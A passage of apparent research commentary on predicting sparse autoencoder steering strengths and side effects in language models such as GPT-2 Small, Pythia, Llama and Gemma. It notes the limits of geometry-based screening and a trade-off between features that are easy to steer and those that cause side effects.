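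That is useful for ordering a list, but a regression on the same measurements explained almost none of the variation in the strengths, partly because the grid was coarse. In one condition, 87 of the 88 features that reached the goal did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so there was little variation to explain, and guessing 3 for every feature would have done nearly as well as the regression. Khan and colleagues had already removed features that hardly affected the output in most conditions, so they did not show that geometry alone can find the features worth steering.

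The predictions in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* helped to choose better features on fresh texts, but the benefits differed by model. In GPT-2 Small, the chosen features had more consistent effects and disturbed other features less. Pythia showed a clear gain in consistency, Llama showed a clear reduction in disturbance, and Gemma showed a partial gain. The best predictor also differed between models, so a planner would have to measure steering effects on some features in each new model before relying on predictions for the rest.

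The two screens can also lead to opposite choices. Steering a feature that has many close neighbours pushes them as well, and Khan and colleagues offer this as the reason crowded features need less strength. The same overlap probably causes side effects. A planner who selects the features that are easiest to steer may therefore get those that cause the most side effects, and can only tell whether the trade-off is acceptable by testing coherence and unrelated behaviour at the planned strength.
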